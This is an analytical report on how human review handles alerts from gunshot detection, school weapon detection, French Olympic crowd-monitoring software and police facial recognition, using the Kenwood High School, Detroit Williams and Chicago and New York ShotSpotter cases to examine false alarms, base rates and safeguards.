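ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system run by the Californian company SoundThinking, has more than 2,000 sensors in New York. It locates a bang by comparing when the sound reaches different sensors. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one sensor registers the bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres closer to the first. The places that fit this description form a curve on a map. A third sensor produces another curve, and the bang came from near the point where the curves cross. The system also uses the angle at which the sound arrives, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021).

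An algorithm flags noises that resemble gunshots and sends the audio to a review centre. A company employee there listens to the recording and looks at its waveform, the number of sensors that picked up the noise and the direction it came from. The reviewer can dismiss the noise, for example as fireworks, or confirm it as gunfire and add that there seem to be several shooters or an automatic weapon.

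According to the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the company designed this review to take less than 60 seconds. In June 2023, police received alerts an average of 43 seconds after the sound. Reviewers dismiss most of what the sensors detect.

This is a form of prior approval, but the person who gives it works for the supplier and has only audio to go on. In Chicago, few steps remained after that before a patrol car was sent. A police analyst reported the alert to the city's emergency communications office, which sent officers with the same priority as for a gun crime in progress. Officers who had the ShotSpotter app on their phones could respond without waiting for a dispatcher.

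### What officers found when they arrived

Chicago's inspector general examined all 50,176 alerts that reviewers had confirmed and dispatchers had acted on between January 2020 and May 2021. The office compared them with the outcomes officers reported.

| Recorded outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a gun-related crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Evidence of another crime | 948 | 1.9% |
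| No crime recorded | 36,326 | 72.4% |
| No outcome entered | 8,346 | 16.6% |

Leaving out the alerts with no outcome raises the gun-crime share to 10.9%. The gun-crime count is fairly generous because it includes every homicide, and a few probably involved other weapons.

The New York auditors found a similar pattern in the months they sampled from 2022 and 2023, when police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%) and found 47 to be unfounded (5%), for example because someone had set off firecrackers. They couldn't confirm the other 771 (82%). Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm, or twice that if two officers attended each one.

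Alerts can also affect people who were not near the noise. The Chicago Office of Inspector General matched 1,056 alerts to stops of 1,740 people, and police recovered a gun in fewer than two in ten of those stops. It also found 1,366 other stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert. In a sample of these, many officers referred to how often alerts occurred in the area. If officers treat frequent alerts as a sign of danger, repeated false alarms can contribute to a stop weeks later.

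### Is an unconfirmed alert a false alarm?

An alert may be correct even if responding officers find no evidence. A shooter can miss, pick up the cartridge cases and drive away before anyone arrives. New York police told the auditors that later investigation may confirm some of these shootings, though the department doesn't track how many.

SoundThinking also objects to the audits' methods. Its *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that the inspector general assessed how police used the tool, rather than the tool itself, and relied on incomplete data. The inspector general agreed that the data were poor. WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts ‘Rarely’ Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime* quotes the office as saying that a well-informed verdict on the system's value might not be possible, and reports that the company pointed to an earlier audit that put the system's accuracy at 97%.

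In June 2023, ShotSpotter's alerts were 95% accurate if only the 47 unfounded ones count as errors, but 13% accurate if every unconfirmed alert does. The share of false alarms was therefore between 5% and 87%, a range too wide for a city to judge whether the reviewers are doing their job well.

Reviewers also can't tell from an unconfirmed alert whether they misheard. Planting recordings of known gunfire and fireworks in their queue would narrow the range of possible error rates.

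### A contract that penalises only missed shots

New York's contract gave the company a reason to confirm doubtful sounds. It set a target of 90% for the following score:

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings the sensors missed + shootings that reviewers or software wrongly dismissed)

The score counts every alert as a success, even if the sound was a firework. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 78%. If reviewers had sent 165 more alerts, all for fireworks, the score would have risen to 270 out of 300, or 90%. The company owed the city a credit worth two weeks of fees if a borough's score fell short in two months of a quarter, but it owed nothing for false alerts.

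A reviewer who is unsure after 40 seconds has to decide anyway, and the contract rewards confirming the alert. Nothing in the audit shows that reviewers deliberately inflated the score, however.

The auditors recommended that the police department evaluate the system more thoroughly before renewing the contract in December 2024. The department refused, saying a lapse might endanger the public. Comptroller Brad Lander then declined to register an extension because he said the extension violated procurement rules (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*). Chicago, once the company's largest customer, stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024.

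### One real gun in 100,000

Guns appear on school cameras much less often than gunfire occurs in the neighbourhoods where New York placed its sensors, so with equally accurate software, a larger share of the school alerts would be false.

Suppose software screens 100,000 events in which someone is holding an object, and one of the objects is a gun. The software detects 99% of guns and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless objects. On average, it produces 0.99 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so about one alert in 100 is real. The next table shows how that share changes when guns are more common.

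| Real guns per 100,000 events | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 99 | 100 | 50% |

To reach 50% with only one gun, the software could flag no more than one harmless object in 100,000, a false positive rate 100 times lower. The same arithmetic applies to other rare events, such as those that crowd cameras are meant to detect.

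A reviewer who receives ten of these alerts a day will see a real gun about once every ten days. Dismissing every alert without looking would be correct 99% of the time, so the reviewer learns that careful checking rarely matters. A different kind of alert system had a similar effect before the 2022 shooting at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff* (Bruggeman, 2022) describes an investigation which found that frequent notifications, including about police activity nearby, had made staff less responsive to alerts.

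Reviewers can also develop the opposite habit and pass on anything doubtful. They may share responsibility for a death if they dismiss a real gun, whereas forwarding a false alarm leaves the decision to the next person. Omnilert already faces a lawsuit over a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a student killed a 16-year-old. An injured student alleges that Omnilert's system was running but failed to detect the handgun beforehand.

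According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that its software flagged in Baltimore County's schools. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to police. If both figures cover the same alerts, fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original flags needed police. Some of the rest involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes.

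### Kenwood High School: cancelled at 7:06, police at 7:23

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while he and his friends waited for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun, and the company's monitoring staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it, Matthews reports. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

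| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

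The principal had no role in deciding whether the alert was real. The district sends notifications to principals only "for awareness purposes". The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text that cancelled the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

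By then officers had drawn their guns. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen said about eight police cars arrived and officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him. Officers handcuffed and searched all four teenagers in the group, according to a later lawsuit.

Omnilert's staff had let the false alarm through, but in a second review, three people looked at the images and correctly concluded within two minutes that the alarm was false. Eleven minutes later, someone who didn't know about their conclusion restarted the response.

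### Findings and a lawsuit

The inspector general's report, released in November 2025, found that the software had issued the alert in response to the position and angle of Allen's hand and an object that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, not the crisp packet alone.

The investigators found no evidence of racial bias, noting that the software analyses moving objects and doesn't take account of race. Error rates would have to be compared across groups to show whether it produces more false alerts for some than for others. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software could not answer.

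The district said administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but investigators could not verify this because they received no attendance records. The investigators recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, training senior school staff and police twice a year, and using the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained its administrators.

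Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. The complaint accuses school officials of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Omnilert*).

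The case may help establish who is responsible when people handle an AI alert badly. Omnilert says its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. But in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026), Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, says the actions of school officials and police don't necessarily erase the company's negligence. The students' lawyers would still have to prove a direct link between the product and the harm.

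### How a cancellation reaches the people acting

The safety officials at Kenwood had the authority to cancel the alert, but canceling it did not stop anyone else who had the image from calling the police. The image had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department.

Suppose each of the 15 recipients has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that all of them notice is 0.95 to the 15th power, or about 46%. So in more than half of cancelled alerts, at least one person would still believe the threat was real. With three recipients, that would happen only about 14% of the time. The 95% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why the inspector general questioned the number of recipients.

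Sending fewer alerts is risky because staff inside a building with a real gunman need to know at once. The district could instead change what recipients see. At Kenwood the cancellation arrived as a separate text, so the original alert could stay open on a phone unchanged. If the alert and video had been on one page that turned grey and displayed "cancelled" across the image, the principal would have had difficulty missing the cancellation.

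Even if an alert is a live page, people can forward copies of it. The lawsuit alleges that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot, which would have kept showing a threat even if the original page changed. The last check therefore has to happen at police dispatch. If each alert has a reference number and dispatchers can look up its current status, they can catch a cancelled alert however the report reached them.

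Police also need a way to stop a response that is already under way. According to WMAR, the inspector general found that the schools lose control of alert notifications once police are involved. At Kenwood, a police liaison had taken part in the cancellation, so at least one person working with the police knew about it 17 minutes before the precinct's first officer arrived.

Chicago had part of what Baltimore County lacked, because its emergency office gave each ShotSpotter alert an event number that in principle let everyone refer to the same record. But the inspector general's outline of the process, which doesn't claim to be complete, includes no step for withdrawing an alert between the sensor's detection and the officers' search of the scene. Officers who respond directly from the app may already be on their way when a reviewer or analyst starts to doubt the alert.

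In 2025 the Maryland General Assembly ordered a study of how schools can best detect weapons and rapidly report them to police. Kenwood's experience suggests that it should also cover how schools can withdraw a report just as quickly.

### What officers are told about certainty

By the time officers reached Kenwood, an uncertain computer alert had become "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". Nobody had seen a gun, although that description sounds as if a witness had. Omnilert's staff had passed the alert on, but the school and police officials who reviewed it next had decided there was no threat.

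The software's probability score could also have misled them. According to the lawsuit, it gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If such scores were reliable, about nine in ten alerts with that score would involve a gun. Across all scores, fewer than one in 100 of the alerts that reached the schools required police. The district has not published results by score, so high-scoring alerts may have been much more accurate than the rest. But until someone checks the scores against outcomes, an officer should not treat 90% as the chance of meeting an armed person.

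Chicago's police directive gave every ShotSpotter alert the priority of a gun crime in progress and warned officers that one or more offenders might be present. The warning is sensible, since officers who expect nothing could die if the alert is real, but it didn't include how often officers could expect to find anything.

A dispatcher could tell officers where the report came from, what a person has confirmed and what is still unknown. For the Kenwood alert, an accurate message would have been: "Camera software flagged a possible handgun. School safety staff reviewed the video and cancelled the alert. The principal is still concerned." Officers might reasonably have gone to look, but they would have had less reason to arrive with guns drawn.

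### Delay against a false dispatch

How sure a reviewer should be before sending police depends on the harm of each possible mistake. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, D the harm of not sending police when it is real, and F the harm of sending them when it is not. Sending police does more good than harm if p × D is greater than (1 − p) × F. If one alert in 100 is real, D has to be more than 99 times F. If p is 13%, the share of alerts that New York police confirmed in June 2023, D has to be more than about seven times F.

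For an immediate threat to life, D may well be that large. A gunshot victim can bleed to death in minutes, and 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in New York that month had no matching emergency call. Officers took an average of 5 minutes 28 seconds to arrive after a call about outdoor shots, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds after a ShotSpotter alert. Police told the auditors that the alerts save more time than this because callers hesitate before they phone.

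The Chicago Office of Inspector General cites research on 68 large metropolitan counties in which ShotSpotter had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. A small benefit in the neighbourhoods with sensors might not show up in county figures. The office also cites a St. Louis study that found 80% more police responses to reported gunfire but no significant fall in crime attributable to the sensors.

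F also varies between false alarms. An officer might spend half an hour looking for cartridge cases on an empty street, but a frightened teenager could be killed if he reaches for his phone while several officers aim at him. Counting these false alarms equally would understate the harm of the second, which depends more on how officers approach than on whether they come at all.

Review can sometimes be improved without delaying the response. A second ShotSpotter reviewer could listen at the same time as the first, and if their judgments differed, police could still send a car but tell the officers that the reviewers disagreed. There is also time to check an alert while officers drive to the scene, about three minutes on average in New York. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival. A dispatcher with access to the alert's status could have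 used that time to find the cancellation and radio the officers before they reached the students.

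## France's crowd-monitoring law: alerts that may not decide anything

At Kenwood, an alert that staff had already cancelled still brought armed police. Before its own system went live, France tried to limit by law what an alert could lead to. Article 10 of a law of 19 May 2023, passed for the 2024 Paris Olympics, allowed a trial in which AI analysed live video from public cameras, but barred the software from deciding anything about anyone by itself. *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report by the trial's evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation), describes what happened to the alerts.

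### What the law allows

The trial covered sports, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, along with their surroundings and the public transport serving them. The prefect, who represents the state locally, had to authorise each use, for a month at most. A decree listed eight events that the software could look for:

- an abandoned object;
- a weapon;
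- a person or vehicle going the wrong way;
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- a crowd surge;
- too dense a crowd;
- the start of a fire.

The law banned facial recognition, other biometric identification, and linking the software to other databases of personal information. The software was only allowed to produce alerts naming the event. Under Article 10, the systems cannot by themselves be the basis for any individual decision or prosecution ("ne peuvent fonder, par eux-mêmes, aucune décision individuelle ni aucun acte de poursuite"). The Conseil constitutionnel (2023), France's constitutional court, upheld the article, partly because people would remain in control at all times.

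The software may only raise alerts, so it may not send a patrol to a crowded platform itself. The ban on individual decisions might not be enough to prevent that, since sending a patrol there is a decision about a place rather than a person. Neither rule specifies how carefully a person must check an alert. An operator who called a patrol after every alert would arguably comply, because a person would still be giving the order.

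### From an alert to a patrol

Only trained and individually authorised members of the police, the fire services and the transport operators' security branches could see the alerts. Each alert gave the camera, the time and the type of event. It didn't mark the part of the image that had triggered it, so the operator had to find the cause, such as a bag or a person on the tracks.

At SNCF, the national railway, alerts appeared in the operators' usual video system. An operator could check any of 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region, including those near the source of the alert, and then call a security team. SNCF was content to have no marker on the image showing what had triggered the alert, because it wanted staff to analyse the scene without being influenced by the software. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, would have liked a marker. Drawing a box around a bag, for example, saves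 the operator time but may also make them more likely to accept the software's classification.

At RATP, operators in one room checked each alert, in pairs if they were unsure, and reported credible ones to the security control room, where staff decided whether to send anyone. During the Cannes film festival, one municipal police officer per shift handled the alerts in a room separate from the main camera centre.

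The decree required operators to keep, for 12 months, a log of who had consulted the data, when and why. They also had to record what they did about each alert. The software couldn't produce this record automatically, so the Paris police filled in a spreadsheet by hand.

The legal record could still omit the software's role. In one case, an SNCF operator saw someone in a tunnel closed to the public after an alert and called a security team. The official report of the offence named the operator but did not mention the algorithm. This fits the law's logic, since a person had established the offence, but the trespasser could not learn from the report why the operator had been looking at that camera.

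### Results for each type of event

From April to December 2024, the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and Cannes tested the software at about 30 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. The table shows the operators' own counts, and the false alarm shares are calculated from them. SNCF's figures cover 56 days, RATP's cover the Olympics, and the police's cover the Paralympics.

| Event | Operator | Alerts | False alarm share | Known response |
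|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden area | SNCF | 893 | 26% | At least three interventions |
| Forbidden area | RATP | 1,546 | 21% | 11 passed to the security control room |
| Abandoned object | SNCF | 629 | 67% | At least one intervention |
| Abandoned object | RATP | 193 | 78% | Two passed on |
| Dense crowd | RATP | 346 | 12% | One passed on |
| Dense crowd | Police | 401 | 10% | Not given separately |
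| Wrong way | Police | 21 | 0% | Not given separately |
| Start of a fire | Police | 7 | 43% | Not given separately |
| Crowd surge | Police | 2 | 0% | Not given separately |

SNCF's figures appear to conflict. It recorded 1,552 alerts in all, of which about 42% were false if its few crowd-density alerts were all correct. For the Olympics alone, it reported 989 alerts, more than 80% of them correct. Only 102 of the correct alerts were for objects and five for dense crowds, which leaves at least 685 for forbidden areas. But SNCF counted only 660 correct forbidden-area alerts over the full 56 days, which appear to include the Olympics. The 80% figure is more doubtful because the totals for the full period come with a breakdown.

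The false alarm share also understates how many alerts were useless. Of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics, 168 were wrong, mostly because the software had classified station furniture, puddles or reflections as abandoned objects. Another 81 correctly identified cleaning equipment that staff had left out. SNCF considered only 21 alerts, or 8%, relevant.

Only Cannes tested weapon detection. As in schools, such detection is prone to false alarms because weapons are rare. At the festival, the software raised alerts when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some of the guns police officers were carrying. It did better at the Christmas market, where the cameras were lower and better adjusted, and it detected soldiers' rifles. Officers who checked one alert there found a blunt katana that someone had won at a fairground stall.

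The Paris police dropped the software for detecting fallen people before live use because it worked so badly. It confused people with objects of similar size and, in Cannes, with the pavement. In both cities, the fire detector reacted to things like illuminated signs and flashing lights on vehicles.

Few alerts led anyone to intervene. SNCF reported seven interventions, including three before the Games. RATP's operators passed 62 cases to the security control room over the whole trial, and a few of these led to an intervention. The Paris police said 55 of their Paralympic alerts had prompted the command room to act, but the Comité d’évaluation credits the software with only one police intervention. The committee's number is probably lower because it counted only incidents that staff would not have detected without AI. The one intervention it counted followed an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne,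 the rowing venue, where the software monitored a large area with no permanent patrols.

Despite the low numbers, the software could be more helpful on an ordinary evening. Police, soldiers and volunteers filled the Olympic sites, so someone on the spot had often already noticed a problem. The committee found the software most useful where there were too few staff to watch an area but enough to reach it quickly. According to the committee, RATP also halved its response time after an alert.

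Nobody knows how many events the software missed, because operators only occasionally watched the same video to note what it had overlooked. The committee also wanted staff to test the software by abandoning bags or entering forbidden areas. RATP considered staging a crowd surge in a closed station but dropped the idea because it wasn't sure the law, which was meant to restrict surveillance, allowed such a test.

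### What operators did with poor alerts

During the 13 days of the Cannes festival, the software raised 37,194 alerts, about two a minute around the clock. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, an average of one every 44 seconds if they had worked without a break. None required anyone to go to the scene. Nearly a third of the alerts went unprocessed, even though a person formally remained in control of the system.

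For later events, Cannes raised the threshold for an alert, chose better cameras and gave officers a better workstation. The officers still saw many errors but said the alerts made more sense. Other operators also reduced the number of alerts by changing detection settings. Some set the crowd detector to respond only to groups of more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. RATP set the speed threshold for a crowd surge so high that it received no surge alerts during the Olympics.

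Higher thresholds give operators more time for each alert, but they can make a detector look better than it is, because a detector that never raises an alert has no false alarms.

SNCF chose its stations based on who could respond. It left out those near the Stade de France, which already had many officers, and those where no one could arrive in time to help. Its operators could not switch off a camera that kept sending false alerts unless an interior ministry representative was present. This protected the settings from misuse, but the operators who first noticed a fault couldn't fix it on their own.

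### Who decides where to look?

The government argues that the software only helps people decide. The law calls this the principle of human primacy, and the state's Olympic coordination office told the committee that it still supported human control and opposed facial recognition for this purpose. The results lend the argument some support. At the Olympics, RATP's operators received 2,085 alerts and passed on just 14, so they weren't sending a patrol for every alert. But many of the correct alerts needed no response because staff were already there, and the count doesn't show whether the operators dismissed the right ones.

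Critics doubt that the operator will stay independent. In an opinion that the committee quotes, the CNCDH (2024), France's human rights commission, warned of automation bias and expected the operator to follow the machine more than control it. The Défenseure des droits, an official who defends people's rights against public bodies, questioned how much freedom staff have after an alert. The human rights league LDH feared that operators would respond to the machine's prompts instead of looking for dangers themselves.

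LDH's objection applies even if every alert is carefully checked. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras on its trains and in its stations, and a few dozen video operators. The Paris police said AI helps by pointing officers to the cameras that need watching. Alerts therefore determine which of thousands of images a person sees, before that person makes any decision. Operators can correct a false alert, but they can't respond to an incident on a camera that nobody is watching.

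After the software flags someone in a forbidden area, an operator may follow them by eye from camera to camera and send officers to stop them. The committee considered this ordinary video surveillance because a person makes each choice. It also concluded that the AI Act's high-risk duties probably would not apply, reasoning that the software improves work a person has already done, although here the alert comes before the person's work.

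The software can draw unfair attention to some groups even without making automatic decisions. The committee gives the example of a stadium where the software watches only the stand with younger or poorer spectators. An operator would see more of their behaviour, even if the operator treated every alert alike. The committee found no such targeting in the trial. But the software sometimes mistook people sitting still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects, so its errors could repeatedly draw attention to them.

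Human operators also have habits and prejudices about where to look, and an alert at least leaves a record. A city could check for unequal attention by logging alerts by place and comparing them with the number of people passing each camera. The French logs recorded the camera and event for each alert, which is some of the data this check would need.

The data protection authority, the CNIL, objects to the detection itself as well as to undue influence on the operator. In a 2022 opinion, it said that automated detection of suspicious behaviour changed both the degree and the nature of street surveillance, and that only a specific law could allow it. An alert therefore needs a legal basis even if a person makes every later decision. For example, a town may not use its street cameras to detect illegally dumped rubbish so that staff can intervene at once, unless a law authorises it (CNIL, 2024).

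Some campaigners also see the trial as a first step towards facial recognition. SNCF operators did suggest searching for particular people in real time, and a RATP employee wanted help with spotting unlicensed street sellers. So far, however, the committee has found no use outside the legal limits. When a marten damaged fibre-optic cables on three successive nights during the Olympics, the Paris police considered using the software to find the cause but doubted that the law covered it, so officers identified the animal by looking through the video themselves.

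### Expiry, revival and a proposal to continue until 2030

The first trial ended on 31 March 2025. Outside the trial, real-time analysis of public video is in principle illegal unless its purpose is purely statistical, according to the CNIL's *Caméras augmentées* (2024).

Parliament's reports favoured another trial. The Sénat, the upper house, judged the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. A report from the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, also called a verdict premature. These conclusions are reasonable because the evaluation covered about nine months, mostly tested one supplier's software and hardly measured missed events. But a longer trial will fill those gaps only if operators collect the missing evidence.

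The bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics extended the trial to 31 December 2027. Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues (2025) proposed deleting the extension in *Amendement N° CL7*, but the amendment failed. In the Assemblée nationale's law committee, one speaker pointed out that the new period would end before the 2030 Games and defended the limit because a trial shouldn't go on forever.

Within months, the government was seeking to extend the trial. The Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) records a debate on 20 May 2026 about article 19 of a public-order bill, which would prolong the trial and widen its scope. The government then proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to restore the article and continue the trial until 31 December 2030. Authorisations for places at risk because of exceptional circumstances could last up to three months and be renewed.

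Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, from the Green group, proposed keeping the 2027 end date and argued that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the system works. The bill appears to have become law no. 2026-798, but the amendments don't show whether the final version kept article 19. The 2030 date is therefore best treated as a proposal, and 31 December 2027 as the established end date.

The bill for the 2030 Games also included the date 30 September 2027, apparently the deadline for the next evaluation report. The government's 2026 amendment would change the year in the law's evaluation clause from 2027 to 2030. If the amendment took effect, the software could stay in use for three more years before Parliament had to receive another report.

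## Police facial recognition: when a match may lead to an arrest

France kept facial recognition out of its crowd-monitoring trial. Elsewhere, police use it in two ways. After a crime, they can search a large collection of photos for faces that resemble an unknown suspect, to get possible names. Live systems use street cameras to compare everyone who walks past with a watch list of people the police already want, and alert police to the location of a possible match.

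Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a facial recognition search. The testimony, expert reports and police rules made public in his lawsuit against the city show in unusual detail how a search can go wrong.

### How a search ranks faces

Police start with a picture called the probe image. Software finds the face in it, turns the features into a mathematical description and compares that with the description of every photo in a database. It gives each photo a similarity score and lists the highest-scoring photos in order. King (2023) explains in *Expert Witness Report*, written for Williams's lawyers, that the score measures resemblance, not the probability that two photos show the same person.

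Some systems show only candidates above a minimum score. The Michigan State Police system instead returned either 243 candidates from each of its two algorithms or none. If the suspect has no photo in the database, every candidate returned is wrong, including the one ranked first.

The top candidate can look convincing because the software chose it for its resemblance to the suspect. Suppose one photo in a million is similar enough to fool a careful viewer. A database of 49 million images, about the size of Michigan's in 2019, would contain about 49 such photos. A search that large should be expected to find several close resemblances, even though one would be striking between two people who met by chance.

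Poor images make this worse because they lower the correct person's score towards strangers' scores. King notes that, under ideal conditions, the best algorithms have reached 99.99% accuracy in US government tests on 12 million mugshots. The same testing programme found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. King's research found more false matches among African Americans, though he could not show that skin tone alone was the cause.

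### From a blurry face to an arrest warrant

On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for Williams by the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers, alleges that police did not try to investigate for five months. In March 2019 a detective requested a facial recognition search, and Detroit's crime intelligence unit forwarded the request to the state police.

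A state examiner cropped a frame from the shop's video. King estimates that the thief's eyes were only 17 to 20 pixels apart in the frame. Suppliers had told him that some software could work reliably at about 35 pixels if the lighting, angle and all other conditions were nearly ideal. The thief's cap hid part of his face, which was in shadow and turned away from the camera.

A photo from Williams's expired driving licence ranked ninth on one algorithm's list, and he did not appear on the other list. His current licence photo was in the same database but on neither list. A search of an FBI system returned no candidates. King argues that these results should have made the police doubt the match.

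The examiner picked Williams after comparing the photos by eye. In the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), she testified that she usually checks about 25 candidates when the probe image is clear and up to 150 when it is not. She examines details such as the eyelids, the nostrils and the edges of the lips, but writes a report only when a comparison produces a lead. In her report on Williams, she described the image quality as "poor". The report listed 13 features of the head and face, and she recorded only five of them without noting an obstruction.

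The match then passed through several more hands.

| Who | What they did | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| State police supervisor | Approved the match in four minutes | The probe image and one photo of Williams |
| Detroit's crime intelligence unit | Forwarded it to the detective | The state's report; nobody compared the faces again |
| Shinola's security consultant | Picked Williams from six photos | The shop's video and a still from it |
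| Police sergeant | Signed the warrant request | The detective's account |
| Prosecutor and magistrate | Authorised the arrest | The detective's account, without the video |

The state's report carried a warning in capital letters that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. The detective needed more evidence, so he arranged a photo line-up. Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court, so he showed the photos to the security consultant, who had not been in the shop during the theft. According to the complaint, another detective had told her that facial recognition had already found a match, and she compared the six photos with a still she had brought.

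The line-up repeated the software's comparison with fewer photos. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the consultant then chose him for the same reason. Even a real eyewitness can make this mistake. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, says in Biometric Update's *Black woman matched by facial recognition alleges police misconduct in lawsuit* that a large enough database will always contain someone who looks like the probe image. Witnesses usually assume that the right person is among the photos, so a search followed by a line-up is unreliable.

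The detective wrote the warrant request on the day of the line-up. It said that "facial recognition came back with a hit" and that the consultant had identified Williams, but omitted that she had never seen the thief in person. The complaint says the sergeant who signed the request worked in timekeeping and had no experience of investigations.

In September 2019, after the magistrate had issued the warrant, Detroit's police stopped allowing facial recognition for non-violent thefts, but the warrant stayed in force. On 9 January 2020, officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. Investigators realised their mistake when he held the picture of the thief next to his own face. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

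After the state examiner, nobody compared Williams with the other candidates, and nobody asked where he had been. The complaint says he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. It also says that police had a number plate from other thefts they linked to the same thief, and that the plate had no connection to Williams. Either fact could have exposed the error because it didn't depend on what Williams looked like.

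In *Police Practices and Training Expert Report*, also written for Williams's side, Tarrant (2023) blames both the detective and a lack of training and supervision. Detroit had given new detectives no formal training in running line-ups or following up leads. In November 2022, the detective testified that he still considered his actions appropriate.

### What Detroit must have before a line-up or an arrest

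Detroit settled the case in June 2024 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The terms appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce them for four years.

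Police may search only with a still image, and only when investigating a murder, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or serious home invasion. A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with the first examiner's match. The paperwork must describe any flaws in the probe image and list other photos of the matched person in the database, with their dates. In Williams's case, that list would have drawn attention to his current licence photo, which the software had not selected.

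Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence, independent of the facial recognition match, indicates that the suspect committed the crime. Other rules deal with the line-up itself:

- the witness must have seen the suspect in person;
- the officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect;
- the witness sees the photos one at a time, and none of them may come from the facial recognition search;
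- nobody may tell the witness that police used facial recognition.

Police may not arrest someone or request a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a witness who picked the same person, even in a properly conducted line-up. They also need "additional independent reliable evidence", such as DNA or phone location data, and written approval from two commanding officers. They must include the report on the match with the warrant request.

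An example with invented numbers shows why the kind of evidence matters. Suppose 50 men look equally like the thief, one of them is the thief, and police pursue one at random. The odds that they have the right man are 1 to 49, a probability of 2%. Suppose also that a witness would identify the suspect 90% of the time if he is the thief and 80% of the time if he is a close lookalike. An identification then multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability to only 2.2%.

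Suppose instead that phone records put the man near the shop at the time of the theft. If the same would be true of 90% of thieves but only 1% of innocent lookalikes, this evidence multiplies the odds that he is the thief by 90 and raises the probability to about 65%. It is far better evidence than the line-up, but more than a third of such arrests would still be wrong. The settlement requires the extra evidence to be reliable but doesn't say how strong it must be, which leaves that judgment largely to the commanders who review it.

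### Nine searches and an unpublished audit

Detroit police used facial recognition nine times in 2025, down from 28 in 2024 and about 100 in 2023, according to figures they gave the local news site BridgeDetroit in 2026. One of the nine searches produced a lead, and all nine were for Black men or boys. The department attributes the fall to the stricter rules and says its count includes searches that the state police run for it.

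The smaller number means fewer chances of a wrongful arrest, but it does not show whether detectives follow the rules on evidence when a search produces a lead. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or conviction.

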